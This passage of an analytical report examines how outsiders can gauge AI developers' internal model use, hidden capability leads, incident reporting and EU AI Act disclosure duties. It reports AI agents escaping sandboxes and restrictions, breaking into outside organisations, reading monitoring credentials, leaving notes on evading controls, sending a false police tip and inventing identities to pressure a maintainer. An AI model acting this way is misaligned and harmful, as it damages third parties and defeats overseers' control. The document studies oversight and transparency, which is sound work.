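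Under either definition, it is hard to say what counts as one model and when its deployment began. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep training an internal model on its own code, connect it to other systems, and split it into variants that develop separately. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and testing. Staff may come to depend on an experimental model without anyone deciding to deploy it. Counting a company's internal deployments is therefore less informative than finding out what the models do and how much of it they do.

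### Why internal use leaves few traces

A model that only employees use attracts no customer complaints or outside tests. It also doesn't need a name, version number or release date, because no customers depend on it staying the same. Physical evidence doesn't help much either, because a data centre looks the same from a satellite whether its chips serve customers or the company's own engineers.

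Outsiders depend on what insiders say about internal models. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta's use of TestGen-LLM is public because Meta engineers wrote an academic paper about it. Stix and colleagues looked for evidence of how long companies keep models to themselves and found only a handful of cases like these.

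Outsiders can learn about an internal deployment without the developer's help if it harms someone, because a victim can notice an attack. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kwon and Casper were therefore slightly too strong in writing that January that information about internal deployment reaches outsiders only when companies choose to release it. But accidents give a skewed picture, because they reveal only the models whose failures affect somebody else.

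### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A footnote defines the 80% figure as the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company calls this conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

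Other definitions give other numbers. Anthropic's leaders have put the share of code written by AI at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. In January an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure was between 70% and 90% for the whole company, while Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own code. The 90% figure had been in the news since 2025, and *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expressed doubt about it at the time. Because definitions vary, a change in the figure from one announcement to the next may not reflect any change in how the company works.

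Outsiders can measure how much public code AI has written, but they can't do the same for Anthropic's private code. A study in *Science* looked at Python functions on GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much faster the company is progressing. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites evidence that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic also expects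 the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Even if the fourfold gain were accurate, its consequences would be disputed. Anthropic estimated that it would need a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a far smaller gain would be enough, with progress doubling if everyone's work sped up about fivefold. The survey result is reassuring if Anthropic's estimate is right, but if Redwood's is right, a fourfold gain would mean that the company is already close to doubling its pace.

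METR has since made its own estimate, using internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. METR published this in November 2026, when Anthropic had newer models than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't settle how to interpret the March survey, but it is more consistent with Redwood's estimate than with Anthropic's.

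In September 2026 Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that it uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Most of Anthropic's research falls into two of the levels between:

- AL3, or "collaborates": the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
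- AL4, or "leads": the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, while a human supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings involve judgement. More than 64% of the work must have been at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the share Claude leads would rise from 26% to over 32%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

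According to the same announcement, about 30,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, which Business Today gives as one or two in every thousand. These figures imply that the agents produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. An outsider can't work out what share of Anthropic's chips the agents used without knowing how much compute a typical agent needs.

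### OpenAI's figures and the problem of comparison

OpenAI's statements are harder to use. By July 2026 the company had disclosed that the proportion of its compute devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Without a starting point, we can infer only that the original proportion was at most 1%, since no proportion can exceed 100%. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

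OpenAI has also set goals for automating its research. Kwon and Casper record that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions that OpenAI published an update on this work in early September. OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had its research intern. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. A system that meets this definition could do most of OpenAI's research or hardly any of it.

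These figures are not comparable, because Anthropic has published the percentages of code lines written by AI and of research tasks led by AI, while OpenAI has published how much a share of compute has grown and a level of ability. AI could write 95% of a company's code and still lead none of its tasks, if people planned and closely directed every one.

Comparing developers' figures for AI-written code can also mislead. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Google put its own figure at more than a quarter in 2024. The gap between these figures and Anthropic's 80% may not mean that Anthropic is far ahead, because the dates are one to two years apart and Nadella and Google weren't necessarily counting lines merged into production, as Anthropic was. Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable measurements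 regularly, but admits that no standard method exists.

None of these figures can yet go into the formula for a risk share, which requires the same input from every developer. The R&D Automation Index could still help readers judge Anthropic's risk per unit of compute, since research that Claude leads offers more opportunities for sabotage than research that people direct closely.

### How the public learned of unreleased models

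Anthropic itself revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, on 7 April 2026 by publishing a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. R&D World reported that Mythos Preview led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks in the card. Staff had already been using the model, since the survey in March asked them about it. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and add that the company set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before making it widely available to staff.

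Anthropic's published risk report of February 2026 covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted that neither the report nor METR's own review of it applied to Mythos Preview. For at least a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and probably longer, its staff were working with a model more capable than any the report covered.

In May 2026 OpenAI publicised the success in mathematics of a second model, which it had designed to work on long tasks. In July it disclosed that it had withdrawn the model from internal use after several incidents, in one of which the model posted its own benchmark results on GitHub against instructions. Transformer calculated that the GitHub incident had taken place at least ten weeks before the disclosure, so it had probably already happened when OpenAI announced the mathematical result. For about two months, outsiders knew about the model's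 success in mathematics but not that it had escaped its restrictions. OpenAI later improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

A day after that disclosure, OpenAI mentioned another unreleased model in its account of the break-in at Hugging Face. It described the model only as "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. The public learned that OpenAI had tested the model without its usual guardrails, but little about what else it could do or how long the company had been using it.

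Outsiders know of Anthropic's newer unreleased models through METR, which received benchmark scores for them, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The scores changed METR's understanding of the company. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace, but this explanation does not fit once the internal models are included.

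In each of these cases, the information came from the developer or from an evaluator it had invited. The developers had a reason to disclose it, such as an achievement to advertise or an incident to explain. A company whose internal model works well and causes no trouble may have no such reason, so outsiders can't assume they have heard of every model.

### Estimating the hidden lead

Even without access, an outsider can roughly estimate how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one:

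$$\text{hidden lead} = \text{yearly progress} \times \text{release lag in years}$$

Yearly progress can come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, the hidden lead is

$$15 \times \tfrac{4}{12} = 5 \text{ points.}$$

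Five points is small compared with the index's uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, about seven points wide.

The release lag is much harder to find than the rate of progress. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. They also report that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in late 2022, and they date its public availability to early 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the pace in GPT-4's time was closer to 8 points a year, and a six-month lag would have hidden about 4 points of progress. For the models of 2026, the available figures are mostly minimums. Mythos Preview was in internal use at least a week before it was announced.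 At least ten weeks passed between the GitHub incident involving OpenAI's long-horizon model and the disclosure of that incident, and the public still couldn't use the model then.

The result is also an average over time, because companies finish and release models in steps. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and releases each one four months after finishing it. The lead is then 7.5 points for four months and zero for the next two, which averages 5 points, although the lead is never 5. Estimating the lead on a particular day requires knowing whether a finished model is waiting for release.

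Estimates of yearly progress are also weak because they usually come from released models, so they miss any acceleration that has only happened internally. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a four-month lag would leave about 10 points of progress unseen instead of 5 (6.5 to 15 across METR's interval).

The formula also fails for a model that its developer never releases, since it has no release lag. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, will probably release none of its earlier models. An estimator can instead use the time since the model entered internal use, but usually only the developer knows this date. Averaging the lags of released models doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out all unreleased models, and those may include the most capable ones, as was the case with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

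A large advance in one dangerous skill may barely show in a general index. Anthropic reported a significant leap in Mythos Preview's ability to attack computer systems, and for some catastrophes that ability matters more than the model's overall score. A company can also have a hidden lead even if it releases its models without delay, because it can let its own copies of a public model work much longer on each problem than customers could afford, and it can remove safeguards that restrict what the model will do.

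Differences between companies' release lags matter more for estimating risk shares than the typical lag does. If all developers held their models back for four months and progressed equally fast, ranking them by their public models would still give the right order. But two companies whose public models score the same could have different lags, with one releasing its models after a month and the other after nine. If both progressed at 15 points a year, the company that waits longer would have internal models 10 points ahead of the other's, and anyone who compared only the public models would underestimate its share of the risk.

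Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons not to release their models. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might be worth more to its developer used internally than sold, and keeping it private would also deny it to competitors. Competition for customers currently pushes companies to release quickly, and it isn't clear which pressure will be stronger.

### What developers could disclose

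Developers could replace much of this estimation with facts. Charnock and colleagues propose that they answer a set of questions about their internally deployed models, in four categories:

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on benchmarks of AI research and coding; the proportion of internal inference that goes to them |
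| Usage | The kinds of task they perform; how long they work without human direction; the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the developer has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and of how well people can monitor the models |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; the behaviours the developer watches for and its planned responses; how often it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access |

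Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report on their internal use of models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They prefer a regular report to adding this information to system cards, because a card usually appears when a company releases a model and would miss work that isn't connected with any release.

One objection to disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. If a company described its newest internal model, competitors might learn about the training run long before the model's release, and details of how the company used the model could reveal which parts of its research were automated. Charnock and colleagues reply that the company could tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay, or publish only general summaries. They argue that this wouldn't go far beyond what companies already reveal. OpenAI, for instance,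 has said that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

Disclosure could also weaken security, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use a description of the monitoring system to evade it. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour safely, but should share details of the safeguards that catch violations only with trusted parties over secure channels. They also argue that some outside scrutiny improves security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company could then fix.

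They would also keep sensitive compute figures confidential to address the danger of a race. They accept that confidentiality can't protect a company's reputation with the regulator itself, but they think early discovery of a bad practice is in the company's interest.

Anthropic used two of these objections when it redacted much of METR's November report. McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The public was told that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but can't fully assess whether this is right or will continue.

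The replies to all three objections depend on moving sensitive facts from a public report to a confidential one. This could help a regulator a great deal, but it would leave the public with summaries, and Charnock and colleagues would for now let developers decide which facts go where. They also name four disclosures to start with, because these would be useful and cost companies little:

- which concerning behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
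- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safety measures apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the comparison of capabilities would directly help an outsider estimate a hidden lead. The other three concern how carefully the company works, which affects its risk per unit of compute. None of the four covers the share of inference that goes to internal models, which would be one of the best guides to the scale of internal use. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has been running, but gave both questions lower priority. If companies disclosed the running times, an outsider could use each company's real lag instead of assuming four months.

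## How incidents become known

An incident here is any harmful or unauthorised action a model takes that its developer didn't intend, which is broader than the legal definitions. Outsiders can sometimes learn of an incident without the developer's help, as they did with the attack on Hugging Face. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside organisations' systems without permission. The public often learned of these incidents months later, and not always from the developer.

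### The main cases of 2026

Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The delay runs from the start of the event until the public knew whose model was responsible. "By" means the developer found out no later than that date.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | By 21 July | 21 July | 13 days | Victim, then developer |
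| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | Government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91–120 days | Developer |
| Google: three companies | May | By 18 September | 18 September | 110–140 days | Developer, after a press inquiry |
| Meta: one company | Before 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August | – | Press, then developer |
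| Anthropic: Philadelphia police website | 18 July | By 9 October | 9 October | 83 days | Developer and victim |
| Anthropic: pressure on a software maintainer | Summer | By 23 October | 23 October | – | Developer |

Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* dates the attack to 8–13 July, which would put OpenAI's disclosure 13 days after the attack began. Tom's Hardware places the attack on the weekend of 11 July, which would make the delay ten days.

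OpenAI's first account was incomplete. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack on Hugging Face, and a few more during other tests. It described these as "a small number of cases". On 26 August OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports on the attack, but Forlini (2026) still found facts that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their work. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models.

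The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

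OpenAI told the government about the breach 83 days after it happened. (Counting from 18 June, the date in America, gives 84 days but mixes two time zones.) At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it emailed the government. The public found out two weeks after that, partly because the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Faster detection would have shortened only the time before OpenAI recorded the breach.

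The Anthropic, Google and Meta break-ins all involved the testing firm Irregular and misconfigured test environments that had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the tests back to April. Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information reported it, and Google confirmed its own after The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI has also disclosed a case from Irregular's tests, in which an invented target happened to share its name with a real website. Of the first five cases in the table, Anthropic's is the only one the developer apparently made public on its own initiative.

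Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to make up example tasks and perform them on random web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The Trump administration responded by telling AI companies to notify anyone their models had affected. Two weeks later, Anthropic described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware.

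Delays of this length seem to be normal. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median delay of 70 days for 59 public incidents listed by Manifold Security, which sells AI security and may benefit from alarm about it. The true median is probably longer. The list covers incidents up to September 2026 that were public by 30 October, so it can't yet include an August incident that takes 100 days to come out. It also leaves out incidents that nobody discloses.

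Counting incidents too early can produce a very different ranking of developers. On 31 August the public knew of five of the organisations in the first five rows of the table: Hugging Face, Anthropic's three and Meta's one. Google's share was zero. By the end of September the total was nine and Google accounted for three of them, although its models had broken into all three companies in May.

### From event to record

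Before an incident enters the public record, people have to detect it, recognise it as an incident, and disclose it. The record can help in estimating a developer's share of risk only if it names the developer.

The number of incidents depends partly on how much a company tests its models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed environment for tests, in 1.5% of runs of a test it could pass only by escaping. At that rate, the same model would make 3,000 attempts in 200,000 runs and 6,000 in 400,000.

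Both developers and the organizations affected often fail to detect incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but Australia's Medicare agency began investigating only after an email from OpenAI. An incident can also make later ones harder to detect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

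People can also detect an event without recognising how serious it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May. An alert followed in June, but the evaluation still went ahead. If "the developer knew" means that somebody at the company had seen the behaviour, OpenAI knew more than a month before the attack began.

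When no outsider has noticed an incident, the developer largely decides whether to disclose it. CNA explained in September that no general US law requires companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Some cases come out through the press instead. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. This happened entirely inside OpenAI, so there was no victim who could have reported it.

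Identifying the developer can be the hardest step for outsiders. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. It reported the attempts on 28 September, 123 days after the first one. The tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Anyone counting incidents by developer has to leave such a case out or guess which developer was involved.

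### Detection and disclosure rates

The detection rate is the fraction of a developer's incidents that the developer notices and recognises. The disclosure rate is the fraction of those that it makes public. Then

$$\text{reported} = \text{true} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{disclosure rate}$$

Suppose that developer A watches its models closely and is open about what it finds, while developer B does neither:

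| Developer | True incidents | Detection rate | Disclosure rate | Reported | Apparent share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 90% | 7.2 | 71% | 33% |
| B | 20 | 30% | 50% | 3.0 | 29% | 67% |

Anyone who relies on the reports will think A has more than twice as many incidents as B, when it has half as many. Companies that behave well therefore look worse. If B improved its monitoring enough to detect 80% of its incidents, it would report 8 and its apparent share would rise from 29% to 53%, even if its actual number of incidents stayed the same.

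Someone who knew both rates could correct the distortion by dividing the number of reports by the combined rate. B's combined rate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, so three reports imply 20 incidents. But outsiders rarely know the rates, and the result depends heavily on them. If they know only that B's combined rate is between 10% and 30%, B could have had anywhere from 10 to 30 incidents. A's share could then be anywhere from 25% to 50%, even if they know A's rates exactly.

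A developer could measure its own detection rate by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors catch, although staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. Outsiders can't calculate the disclosure rate because they don't have the company's internal log to compare with what it has published. The size of a company's review only roughly indicates how hard it has looked. Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 test runs and OpenAI's covered billions of training and evaluation runs, but they may have searched for different things.

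The formula covers only what developers reveal themselves, while several of the 2026 cases came out through someone else. Let $d$ be the detection rate, $p$ the disclosure rate and $q$ the chance that a victim, journalist or researcher reveals an incident without the developer's help. If the two routes are independent, the chance that the public hears of an incident is

$$1 - (1 - dp)(1 - q)$$

With $q$ at 20%, the public would hear of about 7.8 of A's incidents and 6.4 of B's. A's apparent share would fall from 71% to 55%, which is still too high but much closer to its true share. Outside discovery helps most with secretive companies because they reveal little themselves.

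$q$ varies widely between incidents. It was close to 100% for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had entered the production servers of a security-conscious company. It may be almost zero when a model tampers with an experiment inside its developer's own systems. Outsiders' counts are therefore more reliable for break-ins at other organisations than for sabotage of research or attempts to evade monitoring, though sabotage and evasion may be more relevant to the risk of losing control of AI.

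### Public incident databases

Two public databases are meant to cover incidents from all developers. People submit news stories and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group those that concern the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and sort news articles. Both depend on public reporting, so neither can correct for a low disclosure rate. Their contents also depend on what interests journalists, who probably give a famous American company more coverage than an obscure one for the same mistake. The table of 2026 cases contains no Chinese developer, which could mean that Chinese models caused fewer incidents or that fewer came to light.

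Grouping reports of the same incident prevents the most obvious double counting. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists five reports of the Medicare breach under incident 1707. But duplicates are harder to recognise when descriptions differ. The database dates the breach to 18 June, whereas the Australian documents date it to 19 June. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* mentions that an Anthropic model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website. These are probably the visa applications that The Insider describes, but someone working from the two articles could easily record two incidents.

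A simple count of entries also ignores severity. The list of Australian government incidents includes both the Medicare breach and a consultancy report with invented references, for which Deloitte gave a partial refund. Each counts as one incident, although only the Medicare breach provides much evidence about whether a developer can control its models.

Even for serious cases, the result depends on what counts as one incident. The first five rows of the table give OpenAI three very different shares:

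- Counting each row as one incident, OpenAI has two of five, or 40%.
- Counting each organisation that a model broke into, it has two of nine, or 22%.
- Counting every organisation that OpenAI notified, it has more than 100 of about 107, or at least 93%.

The last figure is surely too high, because OpenAI's notifications cover minor effects on outside websites as well as break-ins, while the other companies' totals include only break-ins. For a fair comparison, every developer would need to have counted the same kinds of event and searched for them equally hard.

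The entries often lack the details needed to correct these problems. Manifold found that only 12% of the incidents in its list came with the exact model and version, and only 24% with a full account of the root cause. Without the model's name, an estimator can't tell whether an incident involved a public product or an internal prototype. Without the cause, it is hard to know whether cases at several companies came from a fault at a shared contractor, as with Irregular, or from separate failures of the companies' own safeguards.

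### Estimating unreported incidents

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many incidents are missing from the record. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

With incidents, two sources take the place of the two batches. Suppose that one source lists 12 incidents and another lists 10, and that 6 appear in both. The first source contains 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, the total $N$ is

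$$N = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The two sources together list 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different incidents. An estimated four more are missing from both, for a total of about 20. With such small numbers, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. A standard approximation puts the upper end of a 95% interval for the total at about 25, and the total can't be below the 16 already listed.

The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. This assumption fails when one disclosure prompts another. Suppose there are 28 incidents. A company lists 12 of them, and journalists working on their own find 7, including 3 on the company's list. The formula correctly gives 12 × 7 ÷ 3 = 28. But if the journalists then read the company's list and write about 3 more of its incidents, they have 10 in total and 6 in common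 with the company. The estimate drops to 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which is 8 too low.

Something like this happened in 2026. Meta's break-in became public within a week of Anthropic's, and Irregular said both involved the same problem with its test environment. After the Hugging Face attack, companies reviewed their old runs and reporters asked about similar cases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a particularly poor pair for this method because they draw on much of the same news coverage.

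Differences in severity can cause the same error even when neither source copies the other. A dramatic break-in is likely to appear in both sources and a minor one in neither, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If journalists instead concentrate on what a company has left out, the overlap is smaller than it would be by chance and the estimate is too high.

The calculation also depends on recognising when two reports describe the same incident. Anthropic and Meta did not publicly name the organisations their models had broken into, so an outsider might miss a match. If there are 6 matches but the outsider finds only 4, the estimate rises from 20 to 30.

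A better pair of sources might be confidential reports that developers file with a regulator and reports collected separately from victims, provided that neither group sees the other's reports before filing. Even this pair could not be used to estimate how many incidents never left the developer's own systems, because the victims' reports could not include them. Statisticians can also use three or more sources and allow for some dependence between them, but this requires far more incidents than are publicly known for most developers.

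## What EU law makes developers disclose

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable AI models to file confidential reports with a regulator. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The provider is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises providers. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

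### How the rules count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the chapter covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass the lower threshold in a little over two hours and the higher one in about ten days.

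Neither threshold is absolute. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model that used less. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that the higher threshold is under review. That threshold is already low for frontier developers, since the low end of the range estimated earlier for OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 was 14 times as high. Crossing it therefore reveals little about a model's size.

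The training compute total includes all computation meant to improve the model before its release. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) lists initial training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Under the guidelines, a provider can estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's parameters and training data, the same two methods that outsiders use.

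Under the guidelines, a provider may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. That error is much smaller than the tenfold range outsiders get for OpenAI, but it can still distort a developer's share. Suppose two developers each report $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If one used 30% less and the other 30% more, the true figures are $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{25}$, and the shares are 35% and 65% instead of 50% each.

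The Act allows the Commission to prescribe a single method so that companies' figures are comparable and verifiable. According to a study for the Commission in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, standard methods are needed because compute is hard to estimate for models with complex designs. The study also discusses the problem of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

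A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Most companies that fine-tune a frontier model therefore report nothing about its training and are missing from a count of providers.

### Notification and documentation

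The first disclosure is a notification to the European Commission, which a provider must make within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it (the Commission's page *Article 52* has the current text). A company that plans a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP knows from the start that the model will cross the threshold, so the Commission should hear of it well before release. The notification date would also help in estimating the release lag, because the time from notification to release is normally an upper limit on how long the company has been using the finished model internally.

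The notification has to include enough information to show that the model meets the condition, which may not require giving the exact FLOP count. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but only if it finds out the model exists. An independent scientific panel can alert it to such models.

Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published one. From the names alone, the public could confirm which models had crossed the threshold and might learn of some that weren't yet on sale.

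Article 53, also on the European Commission's website, requires technical documentation for each model. Annex XI to the Act specifies the contents, which include the model's design, number of parameters, training process, compute and energy consumption. Outsiders would be able to answer most of their questions about a closed model's training run from this document, but the provider only has to keep it ready for the AI Office, which receives it on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them.

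Companies that build the model into their own products, called downstream providers, get a different document without having to ask. It covers what the model can and can't do, its architecture and parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Annex XII, which sets the minimum contents, does not include training compute. A provider that learns the parameter count may still lack the amount of training data, which it would also need to estimate training FLOP.

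The public receives a summary of the content used for training, which mainly helps copyright holders. Developers who publish their models' parameters under an open-source licence do not have to produce the other two documents, unless the model has systemic risk.

These disclosures all concern individual models. Articles 52 and 53 don't require a company to report how many chips it uses or how it divides them among research, customers and internal work. The Commission could add up the training compute of every model reported to it, but it would still lack the denominator for a measure based on total compute.

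### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. Independent experts therefore drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the Code can use it to show it complies with the Act. According to the law firm Sidley, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models have systemic risk.

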